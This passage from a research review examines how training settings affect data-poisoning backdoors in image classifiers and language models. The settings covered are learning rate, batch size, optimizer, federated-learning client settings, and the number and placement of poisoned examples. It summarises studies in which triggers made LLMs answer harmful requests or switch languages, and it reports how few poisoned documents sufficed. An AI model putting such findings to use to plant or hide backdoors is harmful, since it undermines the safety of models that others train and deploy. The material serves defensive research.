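| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.8% |
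| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% | 92.0% |
| Optimized to be the worst case | 62.7% | 79.9% | 91.8% |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.4% |

Training with optimized patches is closest to adversarial training, and it barely helped, although it took six hours instead of 17 minutes. Patches taken from other images worked best, which Geiping and colleagues note is equivalent to CutMix. The optimized patches' poor performance seems to conflict with the finding by Gao and colleagues that worst-case alterations work better than random ones. However, the worst possible patch is hard to find by optimization, so the search may have failed.

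Geiping and colleagues tested ordinary adversarial training against a different attack, which has no trigger and instead uses slightly altered training images to make the network misclassify one chosen test image. With a limit of 8 levels, adversarial training cut the attack's success from 100% to 5%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 77.8% and training took about five times as long. The poison consisted of small changes in pixel values, the kind that L∞ training is designed to withstand.

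### Triggers that training creates by itself

Fast adversarial training saves time by computing each alteration to an image in a single gradient step, but the network can suddenly lose its resistance to stronger alterations while still handling the single-step ones it trains on. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that this collapse resembles learning a backdoor. The alterations computed for each class come to share a pattern, and the network learns to predict the class from that pattern instead of from the image.

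To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 16 levels. After the collapse, its accuracy was 76.6% on single-step alterations and 0% on ten-step ones. They then added a small term to the loss that discouraged alterations from resembling the average for their class. With this term, the collapse did not occur, and accuracy on ten-step alterations was 34.0%.

An engineer could easily miss such a collapse, because the collapsed network scored higher on clean images (80.8%) than the network that avoided the collapse (73.3%). Anyone choosing between them by clean accuracy would pick the one that had learned the shortcut.

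## How do the learning rate, batch size and optimizer affect trigger learning?

Studies disagree on whether a higher learning rate helps or hurts the attacker, mostly because they apply it to different data. Larger steps on poisoned examples teach the trigger faster, while larger steps on clean examples erase it faster. Ordinary training uses the same rate for both, and in that setting a higher rate has usually helped the attacker. Batch size and the choice of optimizer also matter, largely because they change the size of the steps, but few studies separate these effects.

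### Two steps of learning and two of forgetting

Take the invented frog-and-bird classifier again, and let v be the amount by which the trigger raises the output. The label on a poisoned frog calls for a rise of 2, and the classifier answers "bird" once the rise exceeds 1. With half the squared error as the loss, a training step on a poisoned example gives

v_new = v + η(2 − v)

Starting from 0 with η = 0.5, v goes to 1 and then 1.5, so the backdoor works after two steps. With η = 0.1, v goes to 0.2 and then 0.38, and takes seven steps to pass 1.

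Now suppose v has reached 1.5 and the engineer continues with clean images only. A clean image has no patch, but networks use the same weights for many features, so clean training tends to disturb the trigger's effect as well. If a clean step pulls v toward 0 as strongly as a poisoned step pulls it toward 2, then

v_new = v − ηv

Two steps at η = 0.5 reduce v to 0.75 and then 0.375, which removes the backdoor. At η = 0.1, two steps reduce v only to 1.35 and then about 1.22, so the backdoor still works.

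In centralized training the two kinds of step are mixed together. If a share p of the steps use poisoned examples, and each clean step pulls with only a fraction c of the strength, v settles on average at

2p / (p + (1 − p)c)

The learning rate η determines how quickly v approaches the value given by this formula, but doesn't change that value. With p at 10% and c at 5%, v settles at about 1.38 and passes 1 after roughly 18 steps at η = 0.5, or 89 steps at η = 0.1. A model trained for 50 steps would therefore learn the backdoor only at the higher rate, while one trained for 200 steps would learn it at either rate. If real networks behave at all like this, the learning rate should matter most in short runs, and fine-tuning runs are often short.

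### Experiments on the learning rate

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on 10,000 examples. The poisoned examples trained it to answer harmful requests followed by three Latin-sounding words, and other examples trained it to refuse such requests without those words. Each run lasted one epoch, about 313 updates with batches of 32, at a constant learning rate. The attack could reach a high success rate at a range of learning rates, but it needed more poisoned examples at lower ones.

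They measured the effect on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, using the backdoor that switches the model from English to German. They fine-tuned it for one epoch on 1,000 examples with a batch size of 1. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers scale the learning rate with a multiplier. Cutting the multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success from 20 to 90.

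At a sixteenth of the learning rate, the attack therefore needed 4.5 times as much poison. In the invented example, where very small steps add up almost in proportion, it would need closer to 16 times as much. Perhaps the increase was smaller because even a model that takes large steps needs a couple of dozen different examples to learn that it should answer in German because of the trigger and not something about the question. Whatever the reason, a low rate would stop an attacker who can place 30 examples but not one who can place 100. Souly and colleagues measured only attack success in this test, so the effect on ordinary performance is unknown. When Zhu and colleagues used a very low rate against triggers in movie reviews, clean accuracy fell by about three points.

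Image classifiers show a smaller effect in the same direction. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) reports attack success on CIFAR-10 for three networks at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02. Attack success was higher at 0.02 in all 36 comparisons, but by only about 1.4 percentage points on average and 4 at most. Many of these attacks already worked more than 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement. CIFAR-10 training also usually takes many epochs, which would give a backdoor time to form at either rate.

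An attacker who controls training can also tune the learning rate. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents (language models that operate software tools) built on Qwen3-8B. They searched for a learning rate that made the attack succeed often but rarely activated the backdoor without the trigger, and their backdoors worked almost 100% of the time.

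In contrast, higher learning rates weakened backdoors when applied to clean data. In federated learning, Lachnit and Karame raised the honest devices' rate from 0.05 to 0.5, which cut peak attack success by 13 percentage points. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) fine-tuned backdoored versions of the language model BERT on clean data. All the backdoors survived at a rate of 2×10⁻⁵, but two older types fell below 50% success at 7×10⁻⁵. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) found a similar decline on three language tasks and warned that high rates may harm performance on clean data. These results fit the explanation, though no study here varied the two rates independently on the same network and trigger, which would be the clearest test.

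### Schedules and warmup

Engineers rarely keep the learning rate constant and often lower it during training, so a poisoned example's influence depends on the rate when it appears. Souly and colleagues repeated their Llama experiment with a rate that started at 5×10⁻⁵ and fell linearly. Compared with a constant rate, the results were similar when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training, but the attack was much less successful when they all came at the end.

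Souly and colleagues matched each poisoned example with a harmful request that the model should refuse, so 100 poisoned examples at the end of a 10,000-example run take up the last 2% of training. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, its average over that 2% is 1% of the starting value. If the poisoned examples are instead spread evenly through the run, the average rate for them is half the starting value, and the GPT-3.5 result suggests that halving the rate only modestly increases the number of poisoned examples needed.

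The learning rate made less difference in a test with much denser poison. Souly and colleagues took the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model at three points in its original pretraining (after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of 143,000 batches) and trained it on batches made up entirely of poisoned text. Pythia's own schedule gives the earliest checkpoint the highest rate. All three checkpoints reached high attack success after about four poisoned batches, whether they kept their original rates or shared the same low rate. The main difference was that the earliest checkpoint's results were noisier at its original rate. Each batch contained 1,024 sequences, so the model saw about 4,100 poisoned examples in a row. Few attackers could arrange that, and so much poison may hide an effect of the learning rate that would appear with less.

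Warmup raises the learning rate gradually from near zero over the first training steps. On CIFAR-10, suitable warmup settings have increased the success of a weak clean-label attack by 22% with one trigger pattern and 6% with another. Networks often learn triggers early, but a slow start evidently doesn't prevent them from learning the trigger later, once the rate has risen.

### Batch size

Each update averages the gradient over the B examples in the batch. A larger batch makes this average less noisy, because its random error shrinks with the square root of B. With a batch of 32, the error is about 18% of that for a single example. A larger batch also means fewer updates per epoch. If the learning rate η stays the same, each example contributes only 1/B as much as it would in a batch of one, so the run resembles one with a much lower rate. Engineers therefore usually raise the learning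 rate along with the batch size. For plain gradient descent, the usual rule is to raise it in proportion.

Changing only the batch size thus also changes the noise, the number of updates and the total distance the weights can travel. This problem affects the most detailed test on language models, *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (2025). Wang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three models (CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART) to describe what Java code does. The trigger was an added line, such as an error message that the program can never print, and the attacker's output was a fixed sentence. They trained for ten epochs on 10,000 examples with a default learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and 200 warmup steps, and they do not mention adjusting either for batch size.

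The table shows what this implies when ten examples are poisoned (a rate of 0.1%). The attack success rates are averages over the three models and three trigger types, and the other rows are calculated from the settings.

| | Batch size 1 | Batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in the whole run | 100,000 | about 3,130 |
| Updates that include a poisoned example | 100 | about 99 |
| Poisoned share of such a batch | 100% | about 3% |
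| Share of the run spent on warmup | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| Average attack success | over 80% | under 5% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that small batches help the attacker because more updates involve poison and clean examples interfere less. The number of poisoned updates can't explain much, because ten poisoned examples scattered over 313 batches almost always land in different batches, so smaller batches would add few such updates. Clean examples do interfere more in larger batches, but under plain gradient descent, a learning rate 32 times higher would largely restore each poisoned example's influence.

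The models' ordinary performance also suggests that the large-batch runs were undertrained. Wang and colleagues scored the descriptions with BLEU-4, which measures overlap with descriptions written by people. Trained on clean data with a batch size of 1, the models scored between 18.3 and 19.3. At a batch size of 32, PLBART's score fell to 2.7. It had barely learned to describe code, so its resistance to the trigger is weak evidence that larger batches protect a model. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ still scored above 17. Average attack success was below 5%, so the attack must have mostly failed on them too. Their results look more like useful protection with a modest drop in score.

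Results with only five poisoned examples are consistent with the same interpretation. A fixed trigger worked on CodeT5 more than 30% of the time with a batch size of 1 and never with larger batches. Even at a batch size of 1, attack success on CodeT5 and PLBART averaged below 0.01% in the first three epochs and rose only later. With so little poison, the attack needs a lot of training to succeed, and anything that reduces training can stop it.

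Wang and colleagues advise developers to use larger batches. That may help when the learning rate stays the same, but many engineers would raise the rate to compensate, which could remove most of the protection. A fair test would compare models trained with different batch sizes that perform equally well on clean data. Batch size might still have some effect if, as Souly and colleagues suspect, a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

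Clean examples can sometimes help a network learn a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to teach a backdoor by itself but teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The effect appeared in language models and in an image classifier. Suppose every frog in a fine-tuning set has a patch and the label "bird". The network can't tell whether the patch or the frog accounts for the label. Adding ordinary frogs with correct labels shows that it is the patch. Mixing more clean data into each batch may therefore reduce the push toward the backdoor while making the trigger easier to identify.

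### SGD and Adam

The basic training update, which multiplies the batch gradient by the learning rate, is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam, a common alternative, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and moves the weight by roughly

η · (average gradient) / √(average squared gradient)

Adam should favor rare features because it divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. Suppose one weight serves only the trigger and receives a gradient g in a share p of the updates and zero in the rest. Its average gradient is pg and its average squared gradient is pg², so Adam moves it by about η√p per update, where η is the learning rate. A weight that receives g in every update moves by η. If 0.1% of updates involve the trigger, the trigger weight moves about 3% as fast as the other weight under Adam, compared with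 0.1% under SGD. In real networks, weights that respond to the trigger also serve other features, so Adam's advantage should be much smaller in practice.

Measured differences between optimizers are small. In the CIFAR-10 comparisons from *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 gave higher attack success than SGD with a learning rate of 0.02 in 26 of 36 cases, lower in eight and equal in two. Adam's results ranged from 2.6 points below SGD's to 5 points above. Doubling SGD's learning rate also raised attack success, so some of Adam's advantage may come from taking larger steps.

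*BackWeak* (2025) tested SGD and Adam with learning rates chosen to keep their steps similarly small, 10⁻⁴ for SGD and 10⁻⁶ for Adam. The attacker plants a backdoor by fine-tuning an image classifier, hoping it will pass to a smaller model trained to imitate the classifier. The attack worked with both optimizers, and *BackWeak* concludes that the choice of optimizer has only a minor influence. It also suggests that a low learning rate helps the backdoor pass to the smaller model, so an attacker who controls training won't always want the highest rate that works.

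*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) made an older claim, on weaker evidence, that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam. Its comparison varies the optimizer used in pretraining, before the poison is introduced, and covers two attacks that use no trigger and target a single test image. With the same image processing in both conditions, one attack succeeded 42% of the time after Adam and 51% after SGD, while the other succeeded 37% of the time after Adam and 12% after SGD. Only the second result supports the claim, and the paper gives no matching Adam results for the two trigger attacks it tested.

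Sensitivity to the optimizer may also depend on the poison. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) tested every combination of three optimizers (SGD, SGD with momentum, and Adam) and three decay schedules on CIFAR-10, using poison meant to lower the classifier's overall accuracy rather than plant a trigger. With the paper's own patterns, test accuracy stayed near 12%, with a spread of about 1 point across the nine combinations. With random noise, accuracy averaged 33%, with a spread of 31 points. It would be easy to run a similar set of tests with triggers.

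Most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. In its usual form, each step shrinks the weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate times the decay setting, so raising the learning rate also strengthens the decay. Direct comparisons of Adam and AdamW on trigger learning are hard to find.

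## In federated learning, can honest participants' settings hold a trigger back?

In federated learning, the poisoned and clean data are on different devices, so the training steps that teach a trigger and those that erase it can use different learning rates. When honest devices use a higher learning rate, more passes through their data or smaller batches, backdoors are usually weaker and fade much sooner after an attack ends. The protection is uneven, though, and one strong attack worked about 85% of the time while it was under way, even with recommended settings. Most of the evidence comes from a single 2025 study of image classifiers.

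### Federated averaging

A server runs the training in rounds. It sends the current model to a random selection of devices, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data for a few epochs and sends back the change in the weights. The server averages these changes, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to the model. This method is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. If a share α of the clients is malicious and all clients have the same amount of data, then

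new model = old model + (1 − α) · honest change + α · malicious change

The server chooses the training settings in advance and sends them to every client. Honest clients follow them, but malicious clients can read them and respond by training with whatever settings best suit their attack.

Suppose 10% of clients are malicious, each client takes one step, and the honest and malicious gradients are equally large and point in opposite directions. If the honest clients use a learning rate of 0.1, they contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the attackers need a learning rate above 0.9 to outweigh them. Doubling the honest rate doubles the rate the attackers need.

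This makes it look as if attackers can always keep up, but there is a limit when clients take many steps per round. In the frog-and-bird example, a malicious client can train only until the trigger raises the output by 2, which fits its poisoned examples perfectly. If all malicious clients do this, and honest training removes a share h of the trigger's effect v each round, then

v_new = v + 0.1(2 − v) − 0.9hv

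and v settles at 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.9h). When h is 5%, v settles at 1.38 and the backdoor works. When h is 20%, v settles at 0.71 and the backdoor fails, whatever learning rate the attackers choose. They can get around the limit by multiplying their change before sending it, as some attacks do, though a very large change is easier for a server to detect.

### Settings in published attacks

Lachnit and Karame found 182 papers on attacks and defenses in federated learning from leading conferences between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 15 proposed backdoor attacks on classifiers and had public code. In almost all of those 15, honest clients trained for two local epochs with a momentum of 0.9. (Momentum adds a fading average of earlier gradients to each step.) The honest clients' other settings varied, with constant learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1. The attackers' settings varied more, with between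 one and 15 local epochs.

The honest participants' learning rate can greatly affect the success of A3FL, a 2023 attack that keeps adjusting its trigger as the model changes. In A3FL's published setup, the honest rate declines gradually from 0.02, then drops abruptly to 0.002 when the attack begins. Smaller honest steps erase less of the trigger, so the drop makes the attack look stronger. When Lachnit and Karame kept the honest rate at 0.02, average attack success after the attack fell by about 42% and the 50%-lifespan by up to 79%. Clean accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%.

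The rerun probably overstates the effect of the drop because it left the malicious rate at 0.002, a tenth of the honest rate, and a real attacker could have raised it. Lower rates late in training are also common. Separately, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, found an error in A3FL's code that allowed poisoned images to have impossible pixel values. Correcting it weakened the attack significantly.

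### Varying one setting at a time

Lachnit and Karame began with a simplified model that treats all honest clients as one learner and all malicious clients as another. They used a tiny network whose task was to identify the larger of a point's two coordinates, and the attackers tried to make it answer wrongly in one triangular region. A higher honest learning rate raised the attackers' average loss over 200 rounds, while raising the malicious rate helped the attackers only up to a certain level. The model favors the honest clients because they have correctly labeled points inside the triangle, whereas in a real attack they would have no images containing the trigger.

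In their main experiments, Lachnit and Karame trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with the data divided unevenly among 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The server picked ten clients per round. By default, honest clients started with a learning rate of 0.1, which shrank by 0.1% each round, and used two local epochs, batches of 64, a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0005. After 1,000 clean rounds, clean accuracy was 86%. The attack then ran for 200 rounds, and training continued for another 4,000 rounds without it.

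They tested four attacks:

- A3FL optimizes its trigger by predicting how the shared model will change.
- Chameleon makes the network's internal representations of poisoned images resemble those of the target class.
- DarkFed uses synthetic images, for attackers who have no data from the task.
- FCBA splits the trigger into parts and trains malicious clients on different combinations of them.

For each honest setting, they tried several values of the attackers' corresponding setting, averaged the attack success rate over the attack window for each value, and took the highest average. The table shows how many percentage points this maximum fell and how much the longest lifespan shrank.

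| Change in the honest setting | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA | Reduction in lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 | 87–100% |
| Momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 | 47–85% |
| Local epochs from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 | over 91% |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | unclear | over 70% |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 | 62–100% |

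The FCBA result for batch size is unclear because some combinations reduced the model to random guessing. FCBA scales up the malicious changes before sending them, which can destabilize training.

Smaller batches for honest participants weakened these backdoors, whereas smaller batches helped the attacker in the centralized tests on code models. In centralized training, smaller batches add both clean and poisoned steps, while in federated learning, reducing the honest participants' batch size adds only clean steps.

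The settings differed widely in how much they lowered clean accuracy. High momentum lowered it most, by up to 24.8 percentage points. Leaving FCBA aside, changing the number of local epochs changed it by less than 3 points, and changing the batch size by less than 1. More weight decay lowered it by at most 2.4 points. A learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same clean accuracy as 0.05 while still weakening the backdoors, so it is a more realistic choice than 0.5. How high the learning rate can go depends on the task. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, raising the honest participants' rate lowered clean accuracy by up to 20.8 points.

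### Weight decay and persistence

More weight decay lowered A3FL's success by only 1.8 points during the attack but by up to 35 points afterward, and it cut the backdoor's lifespan by 96%. One likely reason is that weight decay shrinks the weights a little at each step, and the shrinkage accumulates. With the default settings, a weight that clean training otherwise left alone would lose very roughly 20% of its size over the 4,000 clean rounds at a weight decay of 0.0001, and 90% at 0.001. Over the 200-round attack, it would lose about 5% at the lower setting and 40% at the higher one, and the attackers would be pushing it back up. In layers followed by normalization, the shrinkage would act more like a higher learning rate, which could also speed up forgetting.

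Lachnit and Karame also fitted a linear regression to their results, using only the honest participants' settings as predictors. Learning rate and the number of local epochs had statistically significant effects on how well the attack worked while it was under way. All the settings except momentum had significant effects on persistence, and batch size and weight decay had the largest effects on lifespan when measured on a common scale.

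The regression's R² was only 0.16 to 0.19, so the honest participants' settings explained less than a fifth of the variation in results. This is partly because the regression left out the type of attack and the attackers' own settings. A straight line also fits poorly when an effect levels off. The regression is useful for ranking the settings, but it can't predict how well a particular configuration would resist an attack.

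### Attackers who respond

An attacker who sees the honest settings can adapt to them. For example, when the honest learning rate was 0.1, doubling the malicious rate to 0.2 raised FCBA's success by about 11 points. Lachnit and Karame simulated two adaptive attackers. The simpler one chose the best response to each honest setting separately, while the more powerful one used an evolutionary search to tune all its settings together.

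They then compared 24 combinations of honest participants' settings, with and without server defenses. They recommend a starting learning rate of 0.15 with the same gradual decay, ten local epochs, batches of 32, a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0005. The table compares the original papers' settings with these recommendations when the server has no defense. In the recommended columns, the attackers used the evolutionary search and attacked for 100 rounds, followed by 1,000 clean rounds.

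| Attack | Attack success, original | Attack success, recommended | Lifespan, original | Lifespan, recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 95.6% | about 85% | 1,000 rounds | at most 14 rounds |
| Chameleon | 72.3% | 12.3% | 312 rounds | 0 |
| DarkFed | 22.4% | 16.7% | 0 | 0 |
| FCBA | 52.6% | 3.4% | 237 rounds | 0 |

A3FL's original backdoor was still working when the test ended, so it may last longer than 1,000 rounds. The recommended settings made the backdoor fade almost immediately after the attack stopped, but did little to prevent it while the attackers were active. This weakness is serious in a system that trains continuously, because the attackers may never leave.

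Lachnit and Karame report that attack success fell by 31 points on average. This average includes FCBA, whose apparent failure is misleading because the attackers wrecked the model instead of planting a backdoor. Clean accuracy during that attack was only 11.6%, little better than guessing among ten classes, so the search had clearly found poor settings for the attackers. Without FCBA, the average reduction is about 25 points, and most of that comes from Chameleon.

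The recommended settings also lowered clean accuracy by up to 5 points when there was no attack, whether the server used no defense or one of two common ones. They can more than triple a client's local training, although Lachnit and Karame argue that they add little or no computation because the model reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. Each round involves ten local epochs instead of two, so a client selected in every round would train for 1,640 epochs instead of 494.

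### Triggers that clean training cannot erase

This approach is limited against IBA, another attack that optimizes its trigger. At every honest learning rate that Lachnit and Karame tested, at least one malicious rate kept attack success above 50% for all 4,000 clean rounds. Dao and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, IBA's trigger could work up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned the model. The trigger is partly an adversarial example because it exploits features that a clean model already associates with the target class, and faster forgetting can't remove a response that clean training produces.

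Some other attacks may also persist. *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of backdoors in federated surveillance systems, concludes that averaging in honest updates cannot by itself remove an established backdoor. Occasional attackers reached a lower peak success rate than continuous ones (57% against 77% under FedAvg), but their backdoors were especially durable. The study varied the attack and not the honest participants' settings, so it does not show whether different settings would have helped.

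### Evidence from other federated studies

No one appears to have directly replicated Lachnit and Karame's experiments, but an earlier study found the same pattern. In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, batch size and number of local epochs on CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious. Attacks were generally more successful with lower learning rates, larger batches and fewer local epochs. Of the ten configurations they singled out as both accurate and highly vulnerable, seven used two local epochs and none used 20. But they list only one set of client settings for each configuration, so their results don't separate the effect of honest clients' settings from that of malicious clients' settings.

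Dao and colleagues varied the *server's* learning rate, which multiplies the averaged change before the server adds it to the model. This rate scales clean and poisoned changes equally, unlike an honest client's rate. With a higher server rate, the model learned a fixed patch trigger faster but also forgot it faster. A rate of 0.1 slowed learning but made the backdoor last longer, and they recommend 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise. This supports the explanation that raising the honest clients' rate holds the trigger back by strengthening only the clean steps.

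Real systems may not allow such control over honest clients. When Lachnit and Karame let each client pick its settings at random, clean accuracy stayed below 25% in four of six tests, and they conclude that honest clients will normally share the same settings. But Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, note that phones and other devices differ in speed and amount of data, so they often run different numbers of local epochs. The server also leaves out devices that take too long. Recommending ten local epochs might therefore exclude slow phones, or only fast phones might follow the recommendation. The random-settings tests varied five settings at once, so they are weak evidence of what happens when only the number of epochs differs.

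Chen and colleagues also argue that many studies exaggerate the threat by assuming too many attackers or by guaranteeing them a place in every round. With fewer attackers, honest participants' settings would be more effective. In the frog-and-bird example, honest training has to remove about 11% of the trigger's effect per round to stop attackers who make up 10% of clients, but only about 1% if they make up 1%.

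The benefit may be harder to obtain without a server. In peer-to-peer federated learning, clients exchange models directly with their neighbors. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) notes that studies of such systems use widely varying learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of local epochs, which makes their claims of robustness hard to compare. Attack success also depends on how clients are connected. With 15% of clients malicious and no defense, its peak on a motion-sensor dataset ranged from 65% in a large, regular network to 98% in a ring.

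Persistence is also poorly documented. *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (2026) reviews 19 studies of attacks that spread a trigger across several clients, and 12 of them report no clean rounds after the attack. FCBA's original paper, one of those that do report them, gives 79.5% attack success on CIFAR-10 after 120 clean rounds. That figure depends on the honest clients' settings during those rounds, so it does not show how long the same backdoor would last under different settings.

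## Does it matter when poisoned examples appear and how they are spread across batches?

Models usually learn a backdoor more efficiently when poisoned examples are scattered across batches than when they are bunched together. For most backdoors, the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the training data. A backdoor learned early in fine-tuning tends to fade. Some backdoors planted in pretraining survive every later stage of training, while others disappear, depending largely on what they make the model do.

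### Number and share

In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, and 100 were not. Each document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and a long run of gibberish. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or word fragments), so together they contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on 260 billion tokens, of which 420,000 (0.00016%, or about one in 620,000) were poisoned.

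Larger models are trained on more data, so comparing model sizes also changes the amount of data. A larger model may learn from fewer examples, which could offset the effect of poisoned documents making up a smaller share of its data. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained their two smaller models, with 600 million and 2 billion parameters, on half and twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time. They ran every configuration three times, training 72 models in total.

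Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, has published charts of when the backdoor appeared. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters began to produce gibberish in response to the trigger after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. This happened about a quarter of the way through training when the data contained 500 poisoned documents, and a little past the middle when it contained 250. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, even though they made up a larger share of its training data than of any other model's.

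The share of poison also mattered little in fine-tuning. In the experiments that taught Llama to answer harmful requests, Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarize the attack success rate with a fitted formula:

0.86 · n^(−0.86^m)

Here n is the size of the dataset and m is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, an attacker who wants 50% success needs about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and only about 20 in a dataset of 100,000.

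This formula's general shape is more trustworthy than its exact numbers. An automated search produced it, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could lead to a different equation. Their formula for GPT-3.5-turbo implies that 80% success takes 32 to 37 poisoned examples over the same range of dataset sizes, but in their experiments it took 50 to 90.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold with a different attack. They added a trigger word to harmful requests and paired them with the one-word answer "Sure". The fine-tuned Llama models often went on to produce harmful answers when a prompt contained the trigger, although the training data contained no harmful answers. The attack's success rate rose sharply at about 50 poisoned examples, and this number hardly changed between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples or between models with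 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

Like Souly and colleagues, Tan and colleagues matched each poisoned example with a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. These refusals help the model learn that the trigger determines whether to refuse. An attacker who can't count on the data containing such refusals might need a different number of poisoned examples.

### Why clean data dilutes poison so little

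The frog-and-bird example shows when only the number of poisoned examples should matter. Each poisoned step moves the trigger's effect v toward 2, and the backdoor works once v passes 1. If clean steps leave v alone, then after N poisoned steps

v = 2[1 − (1 − η)^N]

The number of clean steps does not appear in this formula. With a learning rate η of 0.005, v passes 1 at the 139th poisoned step, however many clean steps come in between.

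Suppose each clean step pulls v back with a fraction c of a poisoned step's strength. Then v can settle above 1 only if c is smaller than roughly the poisoning rate. At a rate of 0.00016%, a clean step would have to pull less than about 1/620,000 as hard as a poisoned one. A rare trigger might come close to this, because ordinary text almost never contains it, so clean steps do little to directly change the model's response to it.

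Clean training slowly weakens backdoors, so a fixed number of poisoned examples should eventually stop being enough as datasets grow, though that limit may be far off. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English language models, scattered triggers made of three Latin words through pretraining data of trillions of tokens. The triggers made the finished models switch from English to French or German with a high success rate, even though training used each poisoned sample only once. This result doesn't show how few samples would have been enough.

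General damage to a model depends more directly on the poisoning rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was approximately

C · ε^a

where ε is the poisoning rate. Doubling the rate therefore multiplies the damage by 2^a. Both C and a changed with model size and training time, so the formula does not give one universal law. The contrast with backdoors makes sense, since clean text directly trains the ordinary predictions that corrupted text spoils, but rarely trains the response to a trigger.

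Extra clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the fine-tuning data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael.

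Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps produced no German, so longer training does not explain the difference. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all of them were. This is an unusual attack, and unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect on its own. Still, the results show that the same number of poisoned examples can produce a backdoor in one dataset but not in another.

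### How densely poison fills a batch

In a realistic attack, each poisoned example would usually be the only poisoned example in its batch. Pythia's pretraining uses about 143,000 batches of 1,024 sequences each, so nearly all of 250 poisoned sequences placed at random would land in different batches.

To test whether the density of poisoned examples matters, Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point. They poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in a batch and used a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The backdoor switches the model from English to German.

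The spacing between poisoned batches made almost no difference. For a given density of poison in each poisoned batch, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether those batches were consecutive or separated by four clean ones. Density had a clearer effect, as the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs eight. At 10% density, each poisoned batch contains about 102 poisoned sequences, so eight batches use about 820. At 50% density, each contains 512, so the same eight steps use about 4,100, or five times as many. The steps apparently don't have to be consecutive, since clean batches in between did little to weaken the attack.

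In practice, the penalty for density was smaller than in this example, because training on denser batches took slightly fewer steps. The model learned more from each step on a dense batch, but not in proportion to the extra poisoned examples.

We would not expect this from the frog-and-bird example. Under plain gradient descent, a batch with five times as much poison moves v about five times as far, so with small steps the total number of poisoned examples needed should barely change. Pythia's training uses Adam, which may explain the difference, because a gradient five times as large does not necessarily produce a step five times as large. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation.

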